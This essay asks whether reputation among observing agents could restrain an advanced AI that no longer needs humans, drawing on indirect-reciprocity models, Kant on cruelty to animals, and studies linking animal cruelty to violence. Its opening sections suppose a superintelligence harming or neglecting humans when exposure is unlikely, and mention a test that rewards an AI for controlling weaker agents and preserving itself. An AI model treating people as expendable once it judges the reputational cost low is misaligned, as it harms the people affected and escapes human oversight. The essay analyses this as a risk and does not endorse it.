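# Whether the treatment of animals affects a person's reputation, and what this implies for humans under advanced AI

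## The argument from animals to AI, and the terms it uses

People often judge someone's character partly by how that person treats animals, and may trust a neighbour less after hearing that he kicks his dog. Some writers on artificial intelligence hope that a similar habit of judgement could protect humans from advanced AI, meaning AI systems so powerful that humans could no longer compel them to behave well. The question is whether such an AI, if it no longer needed humans, might still treat them well because other powerful agents were watching.

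The question excludes usefulness because being useful has given people much of their protection in the past. In a Carnegie Council talk on his book *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2017) argued that twentieth-century states, including dictatorships, paid for the health and schooling of the masses because they needed soldiers and workers. He suggested that this need might end but did not predict that it would. People who were no longer needed would have to rely on some other protection.

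### Why animals are the usual comparison

Animals already live in roughly that position. They are weaker than the people who control them. A pig cannot later repay a farmer's kindness, or organise other pigs against him if he is cruel. The people who hold this power also hire, marry and lend money to one another, and they form opinions of one another as they do so.

Harari made the comparison in the book itself, while discussing how super-intelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary flesh-and-blood people. His advice, as quoted on the quotation site Quotewise, was to start with how humans treat their less intelligent animal cousins. He conceded that this is "not a perfect analogy" but called it "the best archetype we can actually observe rather than just imagine". We can observe how humans treat animals, but concluding anything about machines from that takes a further step.

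The comparison is older than Harari's book. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked how bad a world run by superhuman intelligence might be, and pointed readers to the different ways people relate to animals. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) argues that the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is indifference rather than malice, and cites human indifference to less intelligent species as the reason to worry.

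Humans have a mixed record with animals, since the same people dote on pets and eat livestock. In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) modelled a "Shepherd Test" on this mixture, which would examine how a capable AI treats weaker agents. To pass, an AI must score high on using those agents, controlling them and preserving itself, while the care it gives them for no direct benefit stays within set bounds. An agent's treatment of the weak could therefore reveal a good deal about it, but not necessarily that it is kind.

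In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans but too weak ever to make humans feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would place no restraint on how people treated them. The argument from reputation adds a third party, who observes how the strong treat the weak.

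Vinge recalled a "Meta-Golden Rule" from the statistician I. J. Good, which tells agents to treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. Vinge admired the rule but found its game-theoretic payoff hard to articulate. The weak have nothing to give in return, but the watcher gives an agent a reason to spare them. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, proposes much the same rule under the name "recurprocity". Under this principle, a superintelligence that treats humans well can hope for similar treatment from its own, more powerful successor. Van Belle has high confidence in the principle, but calls such confidence ratings subjective and acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports the principle.

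For the first act to influence the second, however, the successor would have to find out how its predecessor had behaved and have some reason to respond in kind. Other observers could respond in the same way, including rival AIs or even aliens, as Miller, Häggström and colleagues suggested in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023), an open letter asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity.

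### Actor, victim, observer, reputation

The argument has three roles. The actor harms or helps the victim, and the observer is a third party who learns of the act and may later deal with the actor. For convenience, "victim" also covers those whom the actor helps. Suppose a man beats his horse, and a neighbour who had been thinking of lending him money hears about it. The man is the actor, the horse is the victim and the neighbour is the observer. In the AI version, the actor is an AI, the victims are humans and the observers are other AIs.

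*Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021) describes reputation broadly, as a set of evaluations that others hold about an individual's qualities. The argument here needs a narrower definition, in which reputation is what observers believe about an actor, so far as it changes how they deal with that actor. If a neighbour thinks a man is a brute but lends him money on the same terms, the bad opinion has not harmed him. The review *Helping in humans and other animals* similarly distinguishes evidence that people care about their reputation from evidence that anybody rewards them for having a good one. In research on human cooperation, it found little real-world evidence of such rewards.

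Law, sympathy and fear of the victim also stop people from hurting animals, and their effects are easily mistaken for those of reputation. A court can fine the man whatever his neighbours think. Someone who cannot bear an animal's pain would hold back even on a desert island. People are careful around bulls because bulls can hurt them. These influences overlap in real cases. A conviction tells the neighbours what happened, so law can affect reputation. The neighbour may also refuse the loan out of pity for the horse, without worrying about the money.

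If observers respond only out of pity for the victim, then humans would get protection only from AIs that already cared about them. The argument from reputation seems to require less, because an AI with no concern for humans might still fear for itself and so avoid another AI that mistreats them.

### Indirect reciprocity

The theory behind this is indirect reciprocity. One party helps another, and a third party who sees or hears of it later treats the helper better as a result. Helping a stranger can therefore benefit the helper even if the two never meet again.

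Researchers usually model indirect reciprocity with a donation game. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) analyses a version in which each round pairs a random donor with a random recipient from a very large population. The donor can pay a cost *c* to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*, or can refuse. A shared social norm then determines whether the donor's reputation is good or bad. Under the best-known norms that sustain cooperation, a donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad, but a good donor can refuse a bad recipient and remain good.

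Animals do not fit this game. Every player is sometimes a donor and sometimes a recipient, so observers who see a donor refuse someone have seen the donor mistreat a player like themselves. They can see why this concerns them without inferring anything about the donor's character. A horse is never a donor, so it has no reputation to lose and cannot refuse anyone help. A neighbour who sees a man beat a horse has to infer something about the man's character to predict how he would treat neighbours.

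Giardini and colleagues describe another family of models, competitive altruism, which is more compatible with that inference. In these models, individuals choose their partners and compete to look like good ones. An observer choosing a partner can use any helpful clue, including how a candidate treats creatures outside the game. But Giardini and colleagues point out that both families of models tend to assume that observers can easily learn what others are like. Real people depend heavily on gossip, which may be biased or dishonest.

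### The four premises

With these terms in hand, the argument from animals to AI comes down to four premises:

1. How an actor treats the weak reflects a disposition that also governs how it treats its equals.
2. Observers infer this, and change how they deal with the actor.
3. The change costs the actor enough to protect the weak.
4. The first three premises hold for AIs judging AIs.

If all four are true, an AI that had no use for humans would still have a selfish reason to treat them well, at least while it had to deal with other AIs. If any one is false, reputation would not protect humans, though sympathy or good design might still stop AIs from treating them badly.

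Premise 2 covers both an observer's belief about an actor and a change in the observer's conduct. According to Giardini and colleagues, people judge both a potential partner's ability and willingness to confer benefits. An observer could decide that an actor is callous and still trade with it because it is competent. Giardini and colleagues cite fieldwork in Dominica and Peru which suggests that a reputation for economic competence affected cooperation in more areas of life than a reputation for being helpful.

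### The deterrence condition

Premise 3 is a claim about amounts, and a short formula makes it exact. Reputation restrains an actor only if

*p* × *L* > *g*

Here *p* is the probability that observers learn of the harm and trace it to the right actor. *L* is the actor's total future loss if they do, as observers offer it worse terms or stop dealing with it. *g* is what the actor gains by harming the victim instead of treating it well. *L* and *g* must be in the same units, whether money, energy or anything else the actor values.

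Suppose that mistreating humans would save an AI resources worth 10 units, and that exposure would lose it trade worth 100 units. Reputation restrains this AI if the chance of exposure is above one in ten. At one in twenty, the expected loss is 5 units, so the AI can expect to gain from the mistreatment. Economists make the same comparison for fines and prison sentences. This comparison assumes that the actor values a gamble at its average outcome. An actor that especially dreads large losses would hold back at a lower chance of exposure.

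The donation game yields a condition of the same form. Glynatsi and colleagues show that a player in good standing does best to help another such player if

(chance of a good name after helping − chance of a good name after refusing) × Δ*v* > *c*

where Δ*v* is how much more a player with a good name earns in the long run than a player with a bad one. Δ*v* corresponds to *L*. The cost *c* is what a refusal saves, so it corresponds to *g*, and the difference in brackets corresponds to *p*.

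The difference in the bracket matters because observers make mistakes in both directions, and some actors get a bad name without having done anything. Suppose observers assign the wrong standing with probability *μ*. Under a norm that approves of helping and condemns refusal, a helper is judged good with probability 1 − *μ* and a refuser with probability *μ*, so the bracket is 1 − 2*μ*. If observers do no better than chance (*μ* = 1/2), the bracket is zero and no loss, however large, deters anyone. Strictly, then, *p* should measure how much the harm raises the actor's chance of a bad name, but the simpler definition is adequate where false accusations are rare.

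*L* depends on how long a bad name lasts. In the simplest case Glynatsi and colleagues analyze, a player's standing reflects only its latest act as donor, and players help those in good standing and refuse the rest. On average, a player is the recipient once before its next turn as donor, so a good name is worth the benefit of one act of help, or Δ*v* = *b*. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a player gains by helping as long as (1 − 2*μ*) × 3 is more than 1, so observers must be wrong less than a third of the time. Norms that make a bad name harder to lose raise Δ*v*, so reputation can deter even when observers are less accurate.

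The formula has no term for the victim's suffering, which affects the actor's reputation only if observers react to it. A grave harm that observers regard as normal, as many people regard farming, may not damage the actor's reputation at all.

### How each premise can fail alone

Premise 1 fails if actors have separate habits for different kinds of victim, so that a man who is harsh with animals is as fair to his colleagues as anyone else. Observers might still believe that harshness to animals predicts unfairness to people, and act on that belief. Animals would then get some protection from a mistaken belief, and might lose it if observers checked whether the belief was true.

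Premise 2 can be false even if the disposition is real, because observers may miss it or decide to tolerate it. Surveys and experiments on how people judge cruelty provide evidence about this premise, but they cannot show whether those judgements are accurate. That requires records of how people who have been cruel later behave.

Premise 3 fails when observers draw the right conclusion and act on it, but the actor still comes out ahead. This can happen because the harm is easy to hide, the actor has plenty of other partners, or the gain is larger than the loss.

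Premise 4 could fail even if the earlier premises are true of people. People judge character from small clues because they cannot read one another's minds. An AI that could inspect and understand a rival's code might have little need to judge the rival by how it treats humans. It might also see no resemblance between itself and humans, and so not take a rival's mistreatment of them as a warning about how the rival would treat it.

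## Kant: cruelty to animals damages character

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known support for the first premise, that one disposition governs how an actor treats both the weak and its equals. He thought that people owe nothing to animals but must not be cruel to them, largely because cruelty damages the character of the person who commits it.

### The old dog and Tom Nero

Kant discussed animals in his university course on ethics, and his students' notes from 1784–85 appear in English in the *Lectures on Ethics*. In the main passage (27:459 in the standard German edition), a man has his dog shot because it can no longer earn its keep. Kant says the man should have looked after the dog until it died, because its long and faithful service is an analogue of merit. In Kant's view, the man does not wrong the dog, which is "incapable of judgment", but he "damages the kindly and humane qualities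 in himself", which he ought to show to other people.

Kant also referred his students to William Hogarth's prints *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751), which had popularized the idea. In them, Tom Nero torments animals, later commits murder and is hanged, and anatomists then crudely dissect his corpse. In the first print, a boy is drawing a hanged man on a wall above Nero's name, so at least one observer already expects him to be hanged. DRZE's *Brutalisation Argument*, a web page from a German bioethics centre, notes that the same reasoning lay behind early animal protection laws.

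Kant wrote in §17 of the *Doctrine of Virtue*, part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797, 6:443), that cruelty to animals dulls a person's "shared feeling of their suffering" and gradually uproots a natural predisposition that helps people behave morally towards one another. *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (Baranzke, 2004) points out that this passage is the only text on the ethics of animals that Kant published himself.

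Kant never authorised the lecture notes, and Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, warns against relying on their exact wording. Camenzind found that different versions of this lecture agree closely. That agreement is weaker evidence of Kant's wording than it seems, because thirteen of the manuscripts from the ethics course go back to a single set of notes, according to Kant in the Classroom, a website about his lectures.

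### Why Kant thought nobody could owe a dog anything

Kant argued in §16 that to have a duty to someone is to be constrained by that individual's will. Only a person can constrain anyone in this way, and by a person Kant meant a being that can act on principles and choose its ends by reason. We must also be able to meet that person in experience, which excludes God and the angels. As far as Kant knew, only human beings satisfy both conditions, so human beings have duties only to themselves and to one another. Kant thought that animals suffer and make choices, unlike Descartes's followers, who regarded them as unfeeling machines, but he held that animals cannot put anyone under an obligation.

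Camenzind replies that this argument may show that animals cannot take part in making moral laws, but it leaves open how those who do make them should treat animals. Similarly, in his political theory, Kant classed women, children and servants as "passive citizens" with no part in legislation, yet the law still protected them.

People can nevertheless have duties that concern animals, which Kant called indirect duties. As Svoboda defines the terms in *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms* (2014), an agent has a direct duty to something if and only if the agent morally owes something to that thing itself. An agent has an indirect duty regarding something if and only if the agent has a direct duty to someone and must treat that thing in a particular way to fulfill it. Broadie and Pybus, in *Kant's Treatment of Animals* (1974), give the example of a borrowed book.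 The borrower has a duty not to damage the book, but owes this duty to the lender.

In the *Lectures*, Kant said that people owe their duties concerning dogs to humanity, but in §17 of the *Metaphysics of Morals* he said that they owe them to themselves. Even gratitude to an old horse or dog, he wrote there, is directly a duty to oneself. Baranzke argues that this change raised the standing of these duties, because Kant thought that without duties to oneself there would be no duties at all.

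Kant's rules still allowed people to kill animals quickly and painlessly, and to work them hard within their strength. He condemned agonising experiments done for "mere speculation" when the experimenter could reach the same end without them. Many societies draw a similar line between cruelty, which is harm to an animal that others regard as needless or enjoyed, and accepted harm, which they treat as normal, as in farming, slaughter, research and pest control. Kant's rules would give limited protection to humans in the animals' position, since a powerful agent could follow the rules and still kill people painlessly and work them hard.

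### Hardening, revealing and failing oneself

Kant's remarks support three claims, which writers often run together:

- Cruelty to animals makes a person harder towards people.
- Cruelty to animals reveals that a person is already hard.
- Cruelty to animals violates a duty to perfect oneself, whatever happens afterwards.

Kant says in the *Lectures* that a man who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men" (Louis Infield's translation). He also makes this claim in §17, where he describes how cruelty dulls sympathy.

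Kant says most plainly in the *Lectures* that a person's treatment of animals reveals his character: "We can judge the heart of a man by his treatment of animals." He also remarks there that a master who turns out his old dog or ass always shows a small mind. In Peter Heath's newer translation, the sentence about hardness supports the same claim, since the cruel man "is also no less hardened towards men". Heath's "is" describes the man's existing character, whereas Infield's "becomes" describes a change in him.

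The best evidence that Kant based his objection on the duty to perfect oneself is his statement in §17 that cruelty to animals is opposed to a person's duty to himself. In notes from a later course, Kant calls any action that torments animals "demeaning to ourselves". Svoboda, in *Duties Regarding Nature* (2012), stresses the word "any". Kant would have had no reason to condemn every such action if he had worried only about a tendency to harm people later.

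Cruelty can harden a person without revealing much about him, or the reverse. A boy whose employer forces him to drown kittens every week may become hardened, but the work reveals little about him because he has no choice. If a grown man kicks a dog once in front of his neighbour, the kick will hardly change him, but the neighbour may learn a good deal about him. The difference matters to anyone who wants to be safe from the man. If cruelty hardens people, stopping him from kicking dogs will keep him from becoming more dangerous, but if it only reveals what he is like, he will be just as dangerous and others will have less evidence of it.

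Only the revealing claim is directly about reputation, because it concerns what an observer can learn. It implies that cruelty has high diagnostic value, meaning that it should greatly change an observer's estimate of what the actor will do in other settings. Someone who accepts the hardening claim might also distrust a man with a long history of cruelty, assuming it has hardened him. The duty to perfect oneself gives observers a reason to disapprove of him but doesn't help them predict his behaviour, since he could fail in that duty and still keep every promise he makes to his neighbours.

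Cholbi (2014), in *A Direct Kantian Duty to Animals*, writes that later research has vindicated Kant, because childhood cruelty to animals predicts later violence. But children who hurt animals may already be callous, in which case their cruelty would predict violence without causing it. The correlation therefore fits both the claim that cruelty reveals a person's character and the claim that it hardens it, and researchers need other evidence to tell the two apart.

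### The causal argument, step by step

Critics usually aim at the hardening claim. The full argument from it to a duty has five premises:

1. Animals behave in ways that resemble human behaviour. A dog's long service resembles a servant's, and its cries resemble a person's.
2. Because of this resemblance, people respond to animals with the same sympathy and gratitude that they feel towards people.
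3. Acting against these feelings weakens them.
4. People with weakened sympathy are more likely to fail in their duties to others.
5. People have a duty to preserve whatever helps them do their duties.

It follows that people have a duty not to be cruel to animals. The first four premises are factual and only the fifth is moral, so the duty depends heavily on psychology.

The first two premises link animals to people by explaining why the same feelings apply to both. The blog post *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018) defends these premises with the example of loyalty. People who value loyalty in humans find it hard to treat a dog's loyalty as worthless. If they do treat it that way, we may wonder how much they value loyalty in humans. This doubt also supports the claim that cruelty reveals character. If an actor has no such feelings, as may be true of an AI, cruelty could not weaken them.

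*Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* objects that Kant thought the analogy was mistaken, and so encouraged people to exploit an error when he should have told them to stop making it. Kant has a partial answer. He thought animals really do resemble humans in their suffering and differ only in lacking reason, so someone who pities a beaten dog is not mistaken about its pain. The answer works less well for gratitude, since Kant did not think a dog could earn merit as a servant can.

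The third premise could turn out to be false. The philosopher Allen Wood imagined that torturing animals made people kinder to one another, perhaps by giving them an outlet for their aggression. Kant's argument would then seem to make it a duty to torture puppies and kittens. Timmermann (2005), in *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, quotes this example with approval but thinks the facts favour Kant, since people who maltreat animals are more likely to treat people badly too. Wood's point holds either way, because if the only reason to spare animals is the effect on people, the animals' safety depends on whether cruelty to them makes people kinder or crueller to one another.

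Kant's own writings cast doubt on the fourth premise. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering, but helps them because it is his duty. Kant thought this man's character had the highest worth. Svoboda concludes that sympathy can help people do their duty to others but is not necessary for it.

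This in turn weakens the fifth premise. Someone with a duty to be punctual has a good reason to own a clock, but does nothing wrong by arriving on time without one. Svoboda argues that the causal argument likewise yields only advice. It gives people a reason to avoid cruelty, which may make their duties harder, but it doesn't show that cruelty is wrong for those who would do their duties anyway.

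### The butcher and the researcher

Kant told his students that in England butchers and doctors did not sit on juries, because they were used to seeing death and had become hardened. If he was right about the practice, the English judged a person's character by their dealings with animals and withheld a position of trust accordingly.

The example raises a problem for his argument, however. A butcher who kills quickly and painlessly does what §17 allows, and a doctor sees death while trying to prevent it. If both become hardened, familiarity with death can harden people even without cruelty. The causal argument would then count against the slaughter Kant permitted as well as the cruelty he condemned. Kant could answer that painless killing does not harden anyone, but then he would have to give up his explanation of the jury rule. He could also say that people's need for meat justifies some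 damage to the butcher's character, though he does not say this in either passage.

In the *Lectures*, Kant said that vivisectionists, who experiment on living animals, certainly act cruelly, but that their praiseworthy aim can justify it. He thought nothing could justify such cruelty for sport. Yet an animal may cry out just as loudly in a necessary experiment as in a frivolous one, and the researcher has to ignore the cries in both. If ignoring cries dulls sympathy, it may do so even when the experiment has a good purpose.

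An experimenter's purpose matters much more to what the experiment reveals about his character than to whether it hardens him. Someone who reluctantly hurts an animal to find a cure for a disease gives observers less reason to suspect callousness than someone who does it for fun. Kant's distinction between permitted and forbidden harm therefore makes more sense if harming animals reveals callousness than if it causes it. The same reasoning suggests why observers might forgive socially accepted harm. Where slaughter is an ordinary job, a butcher's work does little to distinguish him from his neighbours, who eat what he sells.

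### The person who keeps animals and people apart

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked why an act that is permissible in itself should brutalise anyone. If people may do anything to animals, then someone who keeps the difference between animals and people in mind should be able to kill animals without becoming a danger to people. Nozick gave the example of a batter, who does not become more likely to hit someone's head because he enjoys hitting a baseball.

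Svoboda describes such a person in more detail and calls him "the principled anthropocentrist". This man has trained himself to distinguish sharply between humans and other creatures, and sincerely believes that harm to animals does not matter. He regularly tortures kittens for amusement but treats people as well as anyone else does. The causal argument gives him no moral reason to stop.

Kant's defenders can dispute Nozick's assumption that feelings follow beliefs. Unlike a baseball, an animal can scream, and people can pity it even when they are sure that it has no moral claim on them. If they keep overriding that pity, their pity for people may weaken too, whatever they believe about the difference between animals and people. But this reply works only for people who still feel pity for animals. The principled anthropocentrist may have lost that pity while still feeling it for people, or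 may never have felt it for animals.

Svoboda therefore gives up the causal argument and relies on the duty to perfect oneself. He proposes that anyone who knowingly causes unnecessary harm to an animal or plant erodes a virtue or develops a vice. Harm is unnecessary if its purpose is trivial, or if a reasonable and less harmful means would achieve the same purpose. On this account, the kitten-torturer violates a duty to himself even if no human ever suffers as a result. The rule also forbids much that Kant allowed. Svoboda thinks it would arguably require many people to become vegetarian or vegan, since they could eat well while causing less harm.

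It is less clear which virtue the kitten-torturer has eroded. His benevolence towards people is intact by assumption, so he must have eroded his benevolence towards animals. Svoboda can say that a good character includes kindness to animals, but then he needs to explain why, if animals have no claim on anyone. The natural explanation is that their suffering matters in itself, but Kant's theory rules that out. If Svoboda means instead that torturing kittens always eventually damages something else in a person's character, that is another psychological claim, and it could be false.

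For this man the first premise is false, and a neighbour who kept away from him after hearing about the kittens would be wrong about the danger. How often observers make this mistake depends on how common such people are, and philosophers cannot find that out from an imaginary case.

### A duty that rests on psychology

Broadie and Pybus raise a more general objection. Kant wanted moral duties to hold for rational beings as such, but if cruelty to animals does make humans unsympathetic, that is only a contingent fact about humans. Broadie and Pybus therefore argue that Kant's indirect duties are not duties in his own sense, and amount to avoiding habits that tend to make people behave badly.

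They add that Kant's argument would also rule out using ordinary objects, such as hammers. Kant classed animals as things, which people may use as mere means. If using animals this way leads people to use one another as mere means, then using a hammer should do the same. Kant cannot exempt hammers by pointing to a morally relevant difference between them and animals, they argue, because the only one he recognised is rationality, which animals also lack.

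The second objection is the weaker of the two. Cholbi explains that, on Kant's view, animals differ from stones and scraps of paper because they can suffer as we do. Using a hammer gives nobody practice in suppressing sympathy, because a hammer does not arouse any. An animal's suffering can arouse sympathy whether or not it gives the animal any moral standing. The causal argument therefore needs only a psychological difference between animals and hammers, not the moral one that Broadie and Pybus look for.

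Kantians disagree about how to answer the objection from contingency. Lara Denis, who defended Kant's account in 2000, considers duties regarding animals genuine and well grounded. Timmermann sides with Broadie and Pybus on this point and holds that they are duties only in a manner of speaking. He compares them to writing a cheque. If a cheque is the only way to repay a debt, the debtor has to write one, but the moral value lies entirely in repaying the debt. In the same way, treating animals decently is a means of looking after one's own moral health. On this view, a contingent fact can settle what someone must do, even though the animal, like the cheque, matters little in itself.

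Baranzke thinks critics have concentrated on the wrong argument, because Kant put §17 among the perfect duties to oneself, which require or forbid definite kinds of action. If his main concern had been the effect on other people, he should have put it among the duties to others. Svoboda agrees that the duty is to oneself but identifies it as the imperfect duty to increase one's own moral perfection, which requires people to adopt an aim but leaves them some choice in how to pursue it. He reaches this by elimination, since cruelty to animals need not involve suicide, drunkenness, lying, avarice, servility or any of the other failings Kant lists as breaches of duties to oneself. People may decline to volunteer at an animal shelter and improve in other ways, but they may not torture animals, because doing so goes against the aim itself.

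Camenzind accepts that the complaint about fragile psychology applies only to the *Lectures* and leaves Kant's published view untouched. That seems too generous to Kant, because §17 also bases the duty on a psychological claim, that cruelty dulls shared feeling. This claim is safer than the one in the *Lectures* because the damage need not affect how the person treats other people. But someone whose sympathy survived years of cruelty, or who had none to begin with, would still be an exception.

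### The complaint on the animal's behalf

Many readers object that Kant's account of why cruelty to animals is wrong seems to leave out the animal. Schopenhauer complained that it turned animals into mere practice for sympathy with humans. Kant held that disregarding an animal's welfare is wrong because it misuses our moral agency. Cholbi argues that this is backwards, and that such disregard misuses our moral agency because it wrongs the animal.

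A related worry is that Kant's view makes kindness selfish, since its purpose is to protect the kind person's character. Svoboda replies that someone who tries to become benevolent without caring how animals fare will fail, just as someone who tries to become a good friend while ignoring the friend's needs will fail. This answers the charge of selfishness well, but it does not meet Cholbi's objection, because on Kant's view even a person who sincerely cares about the dog owes it nothing.

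Christine Korsgaard answers the objection by arguing, within a broadly Kantian theory, that people have duties to animals themselves. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she starts from the idea that people cannot rationally pursue something without taking it to be good. Much of what they pursue, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain, is good for them because they are animals with feelings, and would be good even if they could not reason. By treating these things as worth having, people treat creatures who can fare well or badly as mattering in themselves. Other animals can also fare well or badly, so consistency requires people to treat them as mattering too.

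A stricter Kantian could reply that food and comfort are worth having only because they sustain a rational being. Korsgaard finds that restriction arbitrary, and it does not match how most people think about their own pain. But this shows only that people do value themselves as feeling creatures, and Korsgaard has to show that they must. Cholbi instead treats animal welfare as a good whose value does not depend on rational beings. Müller's *Kantianism for Animals* (2022) extends the duty to promote the happiness of others to animals.

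Observers can judge an actor's character without settling this dispute. A neighbour deciding whether to lend money to the man who shot his own dog can consider what the man is like without deciding whether he wronged the dog. If Korsgaard is right, though, the neighbour also has a reason to object on the dog's behalf, even if the man is safe to lend to.

Timmermann thinks that animal pain matters directly, but he still finds some use for Kant's analogy. A man who has his old dog put down painlessly after ten years of service may cause it no suffering. Timmermann suggests that if there is still something ungrateful about this, it is only because the dog's service resembles a person's.

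## Whether cruelty to animals predicts violence against people

Kant claimed that cruelty to animals hardens people and that it reveals people who are already hard. Both claims are partly factual, and psychiatrists and criminologists have since looked for evidence by studying prisoners, schoolchildren, arrest records and counties. Some of this evidence concerns whether people who are cruel to animals harm other people more often than everyone else does, and the rest concerns whether the cruelty helps to make them violent.

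An observer deciding whether to trust someone only needs to know whether cruelty to animals predicts violence against people. Suppose men who beat their horses are more likely to beat their wives. A woman thinking of marrying a man who beats his horse then has reason to worry, whether beating the horse made him crueler or a brutal father taught him to hit anything that disobeyed. Kant's claim that cruelty to animals hardens a person toward other people requires causation, which is much harder to establish.

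### How much one act tells an observer

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how to calculate an act's diagnostic value, meaning how far the act should change an observer's expectations of the actor. The figures in the following example are hypothetical.

Suppose that 5% of people are violent, and that 30% of violent people and 10% of the rest have been cruel to an animal. A town of 1,000 people would then have 50 violent people, 15 of whom have been cruel, and 950 others, 95 of whom have been cruel. Someone known only to have been cruel is one of these 110 people, so the chance that he is violent is 15 in 110, or about 14%. That is nearly three times the average for the town, although about six out of seven cruel people are not violent.

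Now suppose that cruelty is more common among non-violent people, 25% of whom have committed it, but just as common as before among violent people. There are still 15 people who are both cruel and violent, but now about 238 who are cruel and not violent. The chance that a cruel person is violent falls to about 6%, so cruelty hardly distinguishes violent people from others.

The general formula is easiest to use with odds:

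odds of violence after the news = odds before × (share of violent people who have been cruel ÷ share of others who have been cruel)

The ratio in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, measures the act's diagnostic value. It is 3 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. If it were 1, the observer would learn nothing from news of the cruelty.

Much of the best-known evidence gives only the numerator of this ratio. According to *Integrating animal cruelty exposure into person-centered models of childhood adversity*, between 50% and 75% of women in violent relationships report that their partner has harmed a pet or threatened to. This doesn't show that most men who harm or threaten a pet are violent to their partners, because that also depends on how many peaceful men do the same.

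### Prisoners and their neighbours

Kellert and Felthous (1985), in *Childhood Cruelty Toward Animals Among Criminals and Noncriminals*, interviewed 152 men in Kansas and Connecticut, including both violent men and ordinary ones. Between them, the men recalled 373 acts of childhood cruelty. Felthous and Kellert later looked more closely at the worst cases among the same men in *Violence Against Animals and People*.

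Staff at two federal prisons rated inmates' aggressiveness from 1 to 10, and the researchers invited inmates with very high or very low scores to take part. For comparison, they picked men at random from lower-middle-class neighbourhoods in Topeka and New Haven. The interviewers asked about 16 kinds of cruelty and did not see the staff's ratings until they had finished.

The table shows the share of each group that recalled a given number of cruel acts. The last column shows the share with a history of "substantial" cruelty, by which Felthous and Kellert meant deliberately, repeatedly and needlessly hurting vertebrates in ways likely to injure them seriously.

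| Group | No acts | 1–2 acts | 3–4 acts | 5 or more acts | Substantial cruelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive criminals (32) | 31% | 28% | 16% | 25% | 50% |
| Moderately aggressive criminals (18) | 56% | 28% | 11% | 6% | 0% |
| Nonaggressive criminals (52) | 52% | 38% | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| Noncriminals (50) | 28% | 56% | 16% | 0% | 6% |

Among these men, 69% of the aggressive criminals and 72% of the noncriminals had been cruel to an animal at least once, so knowing this about a man would not have helped an observer tell which group he belonged to. A history of substantial cruelty was far more informative, since the aggressive criminals were about eight times as likely as the noncriminals to have one. If that ratio held in the illustrative town, hearing of such a history should raise an observer's estimate from 5% to about 30%.

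The ratio is fragile, however, because it depends on three noncriminals. If six of the fifty had such a history, the estimate would be about 18%. The researchers also compared the most aggressive inmates with the least aggressive, which tends to exaggerate differences. None of the 18 moderately aggressive inmates had a history of substantial cruelty, although one would expect a few if cruelty rose steadily with violence.

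The individual histories are less consistent than the percentages suggest. One "nonaggressive" inmate, who behaved well in prison, had knocked out opponents with a baseball bat outside it. Another had killed a man in the Navy. But the nonaggressive inmate who had committed the widest variety of cruelties, including tying up a raccoon as a boy and throwing knives at it, had no adult history of violence against people. One of the aggressive men loved the dog he kept for nine years but broke the bones of cats. Felthous and Kellert declined to conclude that childhood cruelty accurately predicts later violence.

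They also acknowledged that prisoners might invent acts of cruelty to look tough. Interviewing their families did not resolve this, because relatives tended to play down early misbehaviour and often had not known about it. If violent men boast about cruelty more than other men do, interviews will make the link look stronger than it is.

### Later prison studies

Earlier research mostly found no link between cruelty to animals and later violence. *The relationship between animal cruelty in children and adolescent and interpersonal violence*, by Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera, describes Felthous and Kellert's review of 15 studies, *Childhood cruelty to animals and later aggression against people* (1987). Five of the studies found a link and ten did not. The five looked at repeated violence and tended to interview people directly. The other ten did not measure repeated violence, and Felthous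 and Kellert attributed the ten studies' results to weak methods of this kind.

That explanation is plausible, because a man who has killed once in a quarrel may not have a violent disposition. But Felthous and Kellert arrived at it after seeing the results, and it favoured their own methods, so it needed to be confirmed with new data.

Some later studies found a link. Merz-Perez and Heide (2004), in *Animal Cruelty*, randomly selected 50 violent and 50 nonviolent inmates from a maximum-security prison in Florida and interviewed 97 of them. The violent inmates were significantly more likely to have been cruel to animals as children, particularly to pets and strays. Tallichet and Hensley (2004), in *Exploring the Link Between Recurrent Acts of Childhood and Adolescent Animal Cruelty*, studied 261 inmates and found that repeated cruelty in youth predicted repeated violence in adulthood. Race,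 education, parents' marital status and an urban or rural upbringing did not account for the result. The only other predictor was the size of an inmate's family.

These studies are not all independent. Of the 32 that Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera reviewed, 18 used prison inmates, and ten of those 18 studies drew on the same two groups of men, one of 180 and one of 261. Anything unusual about those 441 men could therefore affect the results of ten studies.

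Prison studies also compare the wrong people for an observer's purposes. Most men who hurt an animal as boys never go to prison, so comparing violent and nonviolent inmates leaves them out. Nonviolent inmates are a poor substitute because they may have been crueller or less cruel as boys than the average man. In Kellert and Felthous's data, 48% of nonaggressive inmates recalled at least one cruel act, compared with 72% of men outside prison.

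The kind of cruelty seems to matter a lot. In *Childhood Cruelty to Animals and Subsequent Violence Against Humans*, Merz-Perez, Heide and Silverman (2001) advised investigators to consider what the child did, to which animal, why, and how the child felt about it afterwards. Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera describe a 2008 study in which Hensley and Tallichet asked inmates why they had been cruel to animals. Inmates often said they had been angry or disliked the animal, but doing it for fun was the only motive that predicted later convictions for violent crime. Kant also thought nothing could excuse cruelty for sport. Enjoyment is the better clue to later violence if many boys lash out at animals in anger or fear and few enjoy tormenting them.

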